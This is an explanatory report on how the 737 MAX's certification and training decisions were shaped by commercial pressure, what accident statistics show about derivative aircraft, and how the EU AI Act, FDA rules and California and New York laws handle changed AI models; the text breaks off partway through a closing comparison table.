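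In November 2014 a human-factors specialist prepared two sets of questions for pilots taking part in tests of the alerting system. One set asked pilots who had flown without the system what kind of alert might have helped them. That set was for Boeing only, because the specialist did not want to suggest to the FAA that the design conflicted with pilots' expectations. The email's partial defence is that these pilots knew nothing about the system and that Boeing had already tried out the design in several demonstrations. Even so, the FAA needed to know what untrained pilots expected, because the training under discussion was so short.

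The target made Boeing wary of its own training equipment. Boeing needed interactive desktop trainers for pilots new to the 737, but in April 2015 the chief technical pilot worried that if the FAA group found out about them, it might require them for experienced pilots too. Boeing had "a contractual obligation" to keep the experienced pilots' course to two days at Level B. He accepted the trainers after discussing them with colleagues. Boeing also kept the roll alerting system, although he later described losing Level B over it as "a planet-killer for the MAX". Employees had to defend additions to the aircraft or its training against the target, but some still went ahead.

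### Lion Air's request for simulator sessions

Airlines could require more training than the FAA did. In June 2017, days before its first MAX was due, Lion Air told Boeing that it had decided to give each pilot moving to the aircraft one simulator session. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Fought Lion Air On Proposed MAX Simulator Training Requirement*, a Boeing employee replied that there was "absolutely no reason" for the session, that only one procedure differed once the engines were running, and that six regulators had accepted the computer course alone. He suggested cheaper alternatives, such as pairing each pilot on a first MAX flight with someone who had flown the aircraft before. He also worried that the session would set a precedent for other customers in the region.

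The chief technical pilot privately attributed the request to the airline's "stupidity". According to the House Committee, he talked one customer out of simulator training, and he later boasted that such efforts saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$".

Lion Air flight 610 crashed sixteen months after this exchange, but the session would not necessarily have prevented the accident. Lion Air had planned a general introduction to the aircraft, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the manuals, so an instructor would have had no reason to simulate a false activation. No finished MAX simulator was available when the airline asked, and the early ones had many faults. In February 2018 a Boeing employee counted 180 discrepancy reports on the one near London Gatwick.

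More generally, Boeing did harm by discouraging an independent check. An airline that trained its own crews in a simulator might have noticed problems that the board had missed. Boeing cited the regulators' agreement as evidence that the airline was wrong, but several of those regulators had relied on the same evaluation.

### The case for a common flight deck

The MAX programme's two most senior managers told the Committee that they wanted the MAX to resemble the Next Generation for safety, so that pilots of mixed fleets would not confuse the two. This is a good argument, and it would apply even if simulators were free. Boeing also accepted that the argument had limits. The programme's head said the company had concluded that pilots could not safely switch between the MAX and the much older second-generation 737 on the same day.

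Cost is also a legitimate consideration. Pilots who spend simulator time on a trivial difference have less time to practise engine failures, and an airline facing high training costs may keep older, less safe aircraft for longer. The FAA itself weighs cost against safety when it considers exceptions, so it would be odd to forbid a manufacturer to think about cost when designing an aircraft.

But the case for making two aircraft alike doesn't justify overstating how alike they are. If a hidden difference remains, pilots used to the older model may be more likely to misunderstand a failure. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the Committee that pilots should have experienced MCAS and its failures in simulations. This training would not have required changing the flight deck.

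The chief project engineer made the weaker argument that a regulator's requiring more training would have meant Boeing had failed to make a safe aircraft. A safe new function can still need practice. If managers treat a request for training as a sign of failure, employees have another reason to resist it.

The two managers also said they had not taken part in negotiating the Southwest contract and were largely unaware of it. If so, the clause cannot have directly influenced their technical decisions. But the technical pilot who dealt with the FAA knew in 2015 that Boeing had a contractual duty to limit training. In December 2014 he had joked that if Boeing lost Level B, he would take the blame for costing it "tens of millions of dollars". The evidence is therefore strong that commercial pressure affected how Boeing presented the aircraft to regulators and airlines. There is moderate evidence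 that it affected decisions about synthetic airspeed, and only weak evidence that it led to the most dangerous features of MCAS. For example, no document described by the Committee shows that Boeing used a single sensor to avoid paying Southwest.

### The criminal case

The criminal case against Boeing concerned what the company told the FAA group that set pilot training. In January 2021 the Justice Department agreed to drop a conspiracy charge after three years if Boeing met the terms of their agreement. Fox Business' *Former Boeing pilot indicted on charges of deceiving safety regulators* puts the agreement's total at $2.5 billion. Most of it, nearly $1.8 billion, was compensation for airlines that had bought the MAX. Another $500 million was for the families of those killed, and $243.6 million was a fine.

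In October 2021 a grand jury indicted the former chief technical pilot on six counts of fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that in a November 2016 simulator session he discovered that MCAS could operate at low speed, contrary to what Boeing had told the FAA group in 2015. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it was not a lie, because nobody had told the two of them. According to the indictment, he then withheld the discovery and twice asked the group to delete MCAS from its report, and airlines therefore bought the aircraft without information that affected its value.

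The jury acquitted him in 2022, which means that prosecutors did not prove his guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The verdict does not settle whether the FAA had accurate information. The FAA group was already unaware of the MCAS redesign when it provisionally approved Level B in August 2016, three months before the simulator session, so the alleged deception could not have caused that approval. An honest report in November might still have led the group to reconsider.

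The case against the company lasted much longer. In 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement, and a judge later rejected a proposed guilty plea. The two sides signed a non-prosecution agreement on May 29, 2025, and the court dismissed the charge on November 6, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation, and safety and quality measures. Fortune (2025) reported that the agreement let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor.

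Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing and leave it with no further punishment. That risk was real, since a jury had acquitted the pilot. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reported that, according to Boeing's lawyer, more than 60 families supported the deal. But other families wanted a trial and petitioned the appeals court to overturn the agreements.

The Fifth Circuit (2026) denied the families' petitions on March 31, finding that the Justice Department had not violated their rights under the law on crime victims. Their lawyer complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now called it too late. In May the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Boeing avoids prosecution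 as long as it complies with the 2025 agreement, according to ch-aviation. A $444.5 million fund for the estates of the 346 victims was about to begin payments in September (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*). The fund averages about $1.3 million per victim.

### Separating the price from the evidence

The manufacturer supplies much of the board's evidence and will usually earn more if training is short. A rule could require it to tell the board about any contract under which money depends on the board's finding. Disclosure would take little effort and would help the board see where to look hardest, but it would not change the manufacturer's incentive.

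Regulators could instead forbid such contracts, but airlines have a fair reason to want them. Southwest was buying an aircraft partly because Boeing had promised that its pilots would need little retraining, and the airline needed some protection if the promise proved false. But a flat payment on every aircraft meant that a small difference in the FAA's judgement could cost Boeing hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas if Boeing had only agreed to reimburse extra training costs, its bill would have risen with the amount of training.

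Separate reporting lines within the company may help less than they seem to. The chief technical pilot did not report to the MAX programme's managers but still felt responsible for its training target. In September 2016, a month after the provisional approval, his team received a company award for helping to develop the Level B course. Congress has since prohibited interference with the Boeing staff who make findings for the FAA, but this may not protect employees who only prepare the evidence. Manufacturers could at least stop rewarding these employees for a particular finding.

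Rules about evidence would probably do more. The FAA could require a manufacturer to register each human-factors study before it begins, to agree on the questions, and to submit all the results, including those it considers unrepresentative. Under such a rule, the FAA would have seen the answers to the questions marked for Boeing only. If the rule had also covered informal simulator trials, the FAA would have seen the test pilot's slow response to MCAS in 2012. Manufacturers might respond by running fewer exploratory tests, so the FAA would also need the staff and simulator time to run some of its own.

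## Whether new type certificates produce safer aircraft

It is far from clear that requiring a new type certificate for the MAX would have prevented the accidents. The FAA would have had to examine the whole aircraft against current standards, and Boeing would have had less to gain from presenting new features as old ones. A government committee concluded that a new certificate would have made no difference, but it asked a narrow question, mostly of people who work within the existing system. Accident records don't settle the matter either.

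### The Special Committee's answer

In April 2019, a month after the second crash, the US Transportation Secretary created a Special Committee of five aviation and safety experts to review how the FAA certifies aircraft. In nearly all its interviews, the committee asked whether a new certificate would have changed the level of scrutiny the MAX received and whether it would have produced a safer aircraft. According to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), the experts the committee interviewed consistently answered no to both questions.

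The committee explained that the FAA uses the same process for new and amended certificates, but a new certificate puts more of the aircraft through it. Boeing would have had to show again that parts carried over unchanged from the 737-800 complied, but MCAS had to go through the process either way. The FAA's rules did not require tests of MCAS with combinations of mechanical and human failures, and a new certificate would not have added that requirement.

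The National Transportation Safety Board's findings give this argument some support. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure notes that the board criticised how manufacturers predict pilots' responses to failures, but did not distinguish between new and amended certificates. The board was concerned that better methods were still not required for functions such as MCAS, even on newly certified designs.

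The choice of interviewees is a weakness. The committee lists 22 presentations: five from trade associations, six from unions and employee associations, four from government bodies, six from companies, including Boeing and Airbus, and one from an individual who had worked on pilot training boards. The answers were more than industry opinion, since pilots' unions and accident investigators had no obvious reason to protect Boeing. But the committee did not publish individual answers, and some of the people it consulted had certified the MAX themselves. It would have been hard for them to say that a new certificate would have brought more scrutiny without criticising their own work.

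The Special Committee also described its approach as "collaborative, not investigatory", and it did not evaluate the aircraft's technology. This approach may have encouraged people to speak freely about the process, but it was a poor way to learn what a different process would have found.

### What each side means by scrutiny

In June 2020 a Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX wrote to a Senate committee that the Special Committee's conclusion was "utterly incorrect". According to the House Committee, the engineer argued that the amended certificate had let the MAX avoid many standards adopted since 1967 and so omit modern features such as better crew alerting. The engineer also said the amended certificate had severely limited the evaluation of human factors.

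The two sides are partly discussing different things, since the Special Committee meant how closely the FAA examines a changed part, and the engineer meant which standards apply and how much of the aircraft they cover. The engineer is right that a new certificate would have made a difference to the standards. Boeing could not have used the exception for impractical standards to keep the old warning system. It would have had to comply, show an equivalent level of safety, or ask publicly for an exemption. But the difference would have been smaller than the engineer's reference to 1967 suggests, because the FAA had already applied the latest standards to much of what Boeing changed.

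The House Committee believes that certifying the MAX as a derivative led Boeing's staff to minimise the effect of new features on systems the FAA had already approved, so they treated MCAS as a discrete addition. It says that certifying the MAX as a new aircraft "may have helped" to reveal the danger. This is plausible, since Boeing could not have revised the previous model's certification documents if there had been no previous model. But Boeing could still have argued from its experience with the 737-800, and a new certificate would not by itself have made it repeat its analysis after enlarging MCAS or correct its assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.

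The Special Committee conceded much of this. It wanted the FAA to consider how a changed item interacts with the rest of the aircraft and how several changes together affect the crew. It also warned that old assumptions may no longer hold when a manufacturer repeatedly adapts the same system, a problem it thought more likely with amended certificates. The two sides largely agree on what the MAX's review lacked but disagree about whether a new certificate would have provided it.

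The Special Committee also assumed in its questions that Boeing would have built the same aircraft under a new certificate, so the interviewees' answers are weak evidence of whether a stricter rule would have led to a better design. In 2011 the industry analyst Richard Aboulafia put the cost of a new design at around $10 billion, against about $3 billion for fitting new engines to the 737. If Boeing had expected to need a new certificate either way, it would have had less reason to choose new engines over the replacement it had been considering since 2005. A new aircraft could have had landing gear tall enough for the larger engines, and might not have needed anything like MCAS. It would also have arrived later and had faults of its own.

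### The 787's batteries

The 787 was a new design with a new type certificate. In January 2013 regulators grounded it worldwide for three and a half months after lithium-ion batteries ignited on two aircraft, one of them a Japan Airlines 787 that had just landed in Boston.

The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in November 2014 that Boeing's safety assessment was incomplete because it had not considered the most severe effects of a battery fire. The FAA had reviewed the assessment and missed the omission. The House Committee saw parallels with the MAX, because in both cases Boeing made flawed assumptions about a failure, and neither its authorized representatives nor the FAA caught the problem.

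Although the FAA had written special conditions for the batteries, nobody made sure that the analysis covered the worst outcome. The case is good evidence that a new certificate alone does not prevent this kind of mistake. It is much weaker evidence that new certificates make no difference on average, because it concerns one system on one aircraft. It also points to a drawback of new designs, which tend to contain more technology that nobody has used in service.

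Some safety problems come from faults in assembly rather than design and have nothing to do with the type of certificate. Beginning in 2010, the FAA found 342 instances of faulty wiring installation on 787s. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, apparently because someone had left out the bolts that secured it.

### Accident rates for the 737 family

If new certificates made aircraft much safer, one might expect derivatives to crash more often. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives hull-loss rates from 1959 to 2025. A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or damages it beyond economic repair. The table shows the rates for the 737 generations and some other aircraft. The departure numbers are estimates calculated from Boeing's accident counts and rates.

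| Aircraft | Design | Departures (millions) | Hull losses | Hull losses with deaths | Hull losses with deaths per million departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737-100 and -200 | New | 59 | 103 | 51 | 0.87 |
| 737-300 to -500 | Derivative | 77 | 68 | 21 | 0.27 |
| 737-600 to -900 | Derivative | 140 | 23 | 11 | 0.08 |
| 737 MAX | Derivative | 7.4 | 2 | 2 | 0.27 |
| A320 family, older engines | New | 190 | 32 | 14 | 0.07 |
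| A320neo family | Derivative | 25 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 |
| DC-10 and MD-10 | New | 9.4 | 28 | 12 | 1.28 |
| MD-11 | Derivative | 3.2 | 11 | 6 | 1.86 |
| A350 | New | 2.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.46 |

The first two derivative generations of the 737 each had a much lower accident rate than the one before, but design does not explain all of the improvement. Flying in general became safer as training, navigation and air traffic control improved, and the fatal accident rate across all jets fell by 60 per cent between the last two decades alone. The rates for each model also include accidents of every cause, so they partly reflect the airlines that flew it and the airports they used. Old aircraft often end up with airlines that have less money for training and maintenance. They are also worth less, so an insurer will write one off after damage that would be worth repairing on a newer aircraft.

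The MAX interrupts the trend, with a rate more than three times that of the Next Generation, but its rate is based on only two accidents in 7.4 million departures. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.03 to 0.98 per million departures, a range that includes the rates of both the Next Generation and the original 737. At the Next Generation's rate, the same number of departures would produce about 0.6 such accidents on average, with a 12 per cent chance of two or more.

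The result is very different if the count stops at the grounding in March 2019. If the MAX had made half a million flights by then, its rate would have been four fatal hull losses per million flights, and an aircraft as safe as the Next Generation would have had only about a 1 in 1,300 chance of two or more. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the count stops just after a crash. The calculation also wrongly assumes that the accidents were independent, when both had the same cause.

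On the same assumption, the MAX has since made about 6.9 million flights without a hull loss. This is reassuring, but a true rate as high as 0.43 per million could still produce such a record about one time in 20. Showing statistically that the modified MAX is as safe as its predecessor will take many more years of flying. The best evidence that the original version was dangerous comes from the investigation of MCAS, which explains why the aircraft crashed, and the accident rate adds little.

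### Comparing new designs with derivatives

These rates can be misleading. The A350, a new design, has a higher rate than the MAX because of a single accident, which is not enough to show that the A350 is more dangerous.

Boeing lists no hull losses for the 787, but an Air India 787 crashed shortly after take-off in June 2025, killing 260 people. Boeing left the accident out because the international group that classifies accidents had not determined its category. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) omits it for a similar reason. The accident may turn out to have nothing to do with the design, but a hull-loss rate of zero is misleading.

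A fairer comparison is between the Next Generation 737 and the older A320 family. Both do the same kind of flying, and both have made well over 100 million flights. The Next Generation 737 descends from an aircraft approved in 1967 and the A320 was a new design in 1988, but their accident rates are almost identical, at 0.08 and 0.07. The A320's figure includes about a decade of flying before the Next Generation entered service, when accidents were more common, so the A320 may be slightly safer than the comparison suggests. Any advantage from the newer certificate still seems to be small.

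Airbus's figures look worse for the 737. Airbus sorts jets into generations by technology, with the MAX in the third and fly-by-wire aircraft such as the A320 and 787 in the fourth. Over the ten years to 2025, the third generation had 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights and the fourth had 0.04. But both generations mix derivatives with new designs, since the fourth includes the A320neo, a derivative, and the third includes the 757 and 767, which were new designs. Airbus also has a commercial interest in the result, since its aircraft made 79 per cent of the fourth generation's flights in 2025.

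Airbus attributes much of the improvement to software that stops pilots from exceeding the aircraft's safe limits. It reports that fatal accidents involving loss of control are 91 per cent less frequent in the fourth generation than in the third. Differences in age and operators could explain part of this, but probably not all. If so, the Boeing engineer has a point about old designs, because a manufacturer that keeps amending one may go without technology that it would routinely include in a new aircraft.

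The A320neo is the derivative most like the MAX. Regulators approved its first version in November 2015, 16 months before the MAX, and an appendix to the Special Committee's report lists it as a significant change too. The A320neo has had one hull loss in about 25 million departures, so the regulatory category they share can't explain why the MAX did worse. The design each aircraft inherited may matter more, since Airbus started from one that already had fly-by-wire controls, whereas Boeing added an automatic function to a much older control system.

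The MD-11, which McDonnell Douglas developed from the DC-10, had a poor record long before the MAX existed. Its fatal hull-loss rate is higher than the DC-10's, even though it flew in a safer era. In November 2025 the left engine of a UPS MD-11 separated from the wing during take-off from Louisville, and 14 people died. The aircraft was 34 years old, so age, maintenance or design could each explain the accident. Many MD-11s have also spent years as freighters, and Boeing does not give separate rates for cargo and passenger flights. With only six fatal hull losses, the MD-11's true rate could be from about 0.7 to 4 per million departures, a range that includes the DC-10's. The MD-11 also predates the changed product rule, so its record does not test how the FAA treats derivatives now.

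### Why old designs can be reliable

A more general argument for derivatives is that nobody can make an airliner reliable by analysis alone. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, John Downer, who studies science and technology at the University of Bristol, starts from the extreme reliability people expect of airliners. To build a system that fails once in 10,000 hours, engineers must understand everything likely to happen to it in that time. To make it ten times more reliable, they must also understand events that are ten times rarer. At some point the tests and models leave out something important that nobody thought of. Downer calls the resulting failures "rational accidents" because they come from beliefs that were reasonable but wrong.

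According to Downer, airliners' critical systems now go more than a billion hours between failures. Testing cannot establish such a figure, because demonstrating it with 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure. The jets in Boeing's statistics have flown fewer than two billion hours in total since 1959.

Downer believes that manufacturers closed the gap by learning from experience. They investigated failures and near misses, corrected what they found, and kept their designs stable enough for the lessons to apply to the next aircraft. This meant delaying or giving up attractive new materials and technologies. In *The Aviation Paradox*, he argues that manufacturers and regulators could not achieve with Concorde, his main counterexample, what they had achieved with other jetliners. He makes a similar point about nuclear reactors, of which only about 400 were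 operating in 2011. Even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, they would not have accumulated a tenth of the hours needed to demonstrate the reliability their regulator requires.

If Downer is right, requiring new designs more often could make flying less safe, at least for a while, because manufacturers would discard parts whose faults they had already found. The 787's batteries fit this account well. But keeping a design only helps if the manufacturer acts on what it learns. Boeing cited the 737's long service to justify keeping its cockpit warnings, despite the three fatal accidents that involved them.

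The argument also implies that an older model's service record is not evidence that a derivative's new parts are safe. The Special Committee described MCAS as an extension of the speed trim system, and said that Boeing had reconfigured a flight control system with 200 million flight hours of safe operation. Even for the old system, 200 million hours without a failure would show only that failures were rarer than about one in 67 million hours, which is well short of the one-in-a-billion target for catastrophic failures. The record provided almost no evidence about MCAS, because speed trim had never moved the stabilizer in response to the angle of attack. Its years of service therefore could not show what would happen if that reading were false.

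Downer thinks the MAX crashes came from avoidable shortcomings in the design, so he does not excuse them as rational accidents. He suspects that Boeing's managers had become less willing to make expensive choices that are hard to justify with numbers, though he admits that a few failures are a small sample for judging a company's culture. He also doubts that rules can solve the problem, because regulators can demand more scrutiny for new designs than for "light modifications" but can never perfectly define a light modification.

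Regulators might do better to apply the distinction between new and derivative designs to each function instead of the whole aircraft. A manufacturer that relied on service experience would have to state how many hours the function had operated in its current role, and restart the count whenever that role changed. The count for MCAS would have started at zero when Boeing first added it to the MAX, and gone back to zero when Boeing extended it to low speeds.

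## When AI law treats a changed model as new

AI developers can change a released product within days, and lawmakers have begun writing rules on which changes require a new assessment. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems with risky uses and for the general-purpose models inside them. California and New York regulate the most powerful models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to AI medical devices before the manufacturer makes them.

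### How models change after release

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer adjusts by training on data. The first and largest round, pre-training, gives the model its general abilities. After release, the developer can train the model further on new data or human feedback, often called fine-tuning. It can also leave the weights alone and change the product around them, for example by connecting the model to a search engine or rewriting the instructions the model receives before each conversation. It can loosen or tighten the filters that block dangerous requests. It can compress the model by storing the weights less precisely or by training a smaller model to imitate it (distillation). Finally, the developer can pre-train a new model from scratch and sell it under almost the same name.

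*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), sorts these changes into four layers: the model, the system around it, the safeguards, and the arrangements for human oversight. As with aircraft, the name is a poor guide to how much has changed.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act reserves its heaviest requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling one, the provider, usually the company that developed it, must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy. Providers of recruitment tools can do the assessment themselves, but some other products need an outside body to do it.

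The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which it defines as a change made after the system goes on sale that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If another company makes the change, it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's obligations. The new assessment may take less work than the first, because the EU's general guide to product rules lets manufacturers skip tests of aspects that a modification does not affect. As with aircraft, someone first has to identify those aspects correctly.

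The Act's definition of the term requires that a change actually affect compliance. *Recital 128*, which explains the term, is slightly wider and covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. The definition should prevail, since recitals explain a law without adding obligations. But a provider often cannot know whether a change has affected accuracy or bias until it has run tests, so the recital is probably the safer guide.

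In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a system that ranks outside applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department then uses the system to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Together, these changes are likely to be a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to classify. The department might retrain the system on the last 12 months of applications, or the vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one. The department might also lower the score needed to reach the shortlist, which may alter who gets an interview even though the code and training data stay the same.

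The Act compares a change with what the initial assessment covered, which is a more stable baseline than the previous version. Small updates can still add up to a substantial change if the provider judges each one separately. CERRE suggests that regulators consider checking for this periodically, although it also worries about the burden. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to the series that includes CERRE's paper. The paper raises the idea of periodic checks even though companies like these would bear much of the cost.

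Another of CERRE's examples resembles the problem with the MAX's angle-of-attack sensors. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate each patient's surgical risk and passes the score to two others, one that advises on anaesthetic doses and one that monitors patients for deterioration on the ward. The first system's provider retrains it on a larger group of patients, as planned in advance, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The update alone is probably not substantial. But a high score now means something slightly different, so the other two systems may receive inputs outside the range on which their makers tested them. The definition applies to one system at a time, and it isn't clear who would have to reassess the other two.

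None of this applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not change the definition of a substantial modification. As of June 2026, the Commission had not yet published its guidance on applying that definition.

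Under the same regulation, a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a particular type and model of AI system before the relevant date can keep selling more without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A significant design change after that date ends the exemption, and the provider must comply in full. An old type certificate has a similar effect, but the changed product rule is more lenient towards parts that a change does not affect. The all-or-nothing European approach is simpler, but it gives providers a reason to delay useful improvements or describe them as insignificant.

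### Changes approved in advance for medical devices

The AI Act exempts changes that the provider planned and assessed at the outset, including changes to systems that keep learning after sale. A provider can therefore reduce its later work by making the initial assessment broad. The FDA has a more developed version of this exemption. A manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again, but in December 2022 Congress authorised the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

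For software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, a plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the software still finds at least as many strokes in a fixed set of test images. The plan would not allow the manufacturer to add treatment recommendations, because that would be a new use.

Congress also dealt with the problem of comparing each version with the last. Many devices reach the US market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. If the earlier device has since changed under a plan, an applicant may compare a new device only with the version that the FDA cleared or approved before those changes, so no new approval can rest on a version that the FDA has never reviewed. Aviation authorities wanted a reference type design for much the same reason.

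Advance approval suits a narrow device because the manufacturer can define correct answers and an acceptable error rate beforehand. A useful plan would be much harder to write for a general-purpose model, since developers often learn the effects of further training only by testing the result. A plan broad enough to cover every likely update might allow changes that nobody had really examined.

### Later versions of general-purpose models

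General-purpose models have no single intended purpose, so a change can't be compared with an assessed purpose. The AI Act places separate obligations on their providers. All of them must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, and most must also document the model. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training compute, the total number of calculations (floating-point operations) used to train it, is more than 10²⁵.

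Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run and includes everything the original provider does to it afterwards, before or after release. The law firm Orrick points out in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that the compute test for a new model applies only to other companies. There is no upper limit on the original provider's changes, so it could double a released model's total training and it would still be the same model.

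This sounds like a very generous form of derivative certification, but the classification matters less than it does for aircraft because some duties apply whether or not a regulator finds that the model is new. The provider must keep its documentation up to date throughout the model's life. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also keep assessing that risk, more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions.

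The classification does affect deadlines. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this deadline to those models "throughout their entire lifecycle". So a heavily retrained version released in late 2026 could apparently use the later deadline if it descended from an old enough pre-training run. This would give a developer some reason to build on the old run, much as Boeing had reasons to build on the 1967 certificate, though the advantage lasts only two years.

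It can be hard to tell when a new version has been released, because developers may put unfinished versions on public comparison websites, offer previews to selected customers, or give some users of an existing product the new version without a general launch. The AI Act exempts testing before release but not testing "in real-world conditions". CERRE notes that high-risk systems have a regulated route for real-world tests, but general-purpose models seem to have none. A changed version might therefore reach many people while its developer still regards it as under development.

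### When another company changes the model

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other.

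The Commission chose a fraction because the compute needed for training is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of data. Training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same documents, so a fixed number would treat the two unequally. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach a third. Its *General FAQ* describes the cases in which a modifier becomes a provider as exceptional.

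The new provider's duties depend on whether the original model had systemic risk. If it did not, the new provider has to document only its own modification and the data it used. If it did, the modified model is presumed to have systemic risk too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and take on the full risk assessment duties.

The test shares some weaknesses with a limit on aircraft growth. It refers to a single modification, so a company that made three changes of 20 per cent each might argue that none of them crossed the threshold. Estimates may also be wrong by up to 30 per cent, so a company reporting 30 per cent of the original compute might have used 39 per cent. The Commission also has to decide who made the modification. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, the answer may depend on which of them controls the weights.

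The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

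### Updating a risk assessment under the Code of Practice

Providers of models with systemic risk can show that they meet their obligations by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Under the code, the provider runs light evaluations, which may be automated, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in advance. It can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, how much computing power the model may use to answer, or "affordances", which include the tools available to the model. If the results are worrying, the provider must assess the model more broadly or in more depth.

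Before a model first goes on the market, its developer must do a full assessment, in which it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that developers must also do this before a significant update. They don't have to repeat parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

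This is more flexible than deciding once whether a model is new, and tests that take little effort can warn a developer that an update has changed the model more than expected. The weak point is the judgement that old results still apply. Boeing made a similar judgement when it decided that its high-speed analysis of MCAS also covered the more powerful version. The Code provides some protection, because the developer must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework in which it justifies its trigger points. The AI Office can then ask why, for example, the trigger points don't include access to new tools.

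The Code also lets developers rely on a comparable model. Developers normally have to arrange independent external evaluations. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they can avoid this by showing, partly through comparable benchmark results, that their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers whose models are "similarly safe or safer" may also be excused from publishing summaries of their safety documents.

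An earlier version of the same model will often be the obvious comparison. That seems reasonable for a slightly compressed copy with the same tools and safeguards. It is riskier if the new version can do things the old one could not, because both may get the same score on a benchmark of written questions. Outside evaluators might notice that the resemblance is superficial, but under the exemption the developer does not have to invite them.

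### California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer, so small updates can together push a model over the threshold. A model trained with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations would become a frontier model if later updates added 10 per cent to that figure, bringing the total to 1.045 × 10²⁶.

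A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report.

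The law does not define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must publish a framework that includes its criteria for deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new report. It must follow this framework and may not make materially false statements about doing so. It can revise its criteria but must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified versions, but they don't have to publish criteria.

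In aviation terms, the manufacturer defines a significant change and then applies that definition itself. The drawback is that a developer that wants fewer reports can define the term narrowly. However, outsiders can compare each company's criteria with its releases and with other companies' criteria. Legislators would also have struggled to write a definition in 2025 that still made sense a few years later. The larger limitation is that the law requires a report but no particular set of tests. A developer can publish the report on the day of release without anyone's approval.

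New York was still considering its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act when California enacted SB 53, according to FPF's *California's SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law. If both states use the same undefined phrase, a developer will probably apply one set of criteria to both.

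### One update under each rule

Suppose a large developer has released a general-purpose model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The developer then trains the model for another 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 10 per cent of the original amount, and lets it control a computer by opening programs, typing and clicking. The developer sells the result as an update to its chat assistant.

| Rule | Does the update count as new or substantially changed? | What the developer must do |
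|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, update by the original developer | No, it is the same model | Update the documentation and continue assessing systemic risk |
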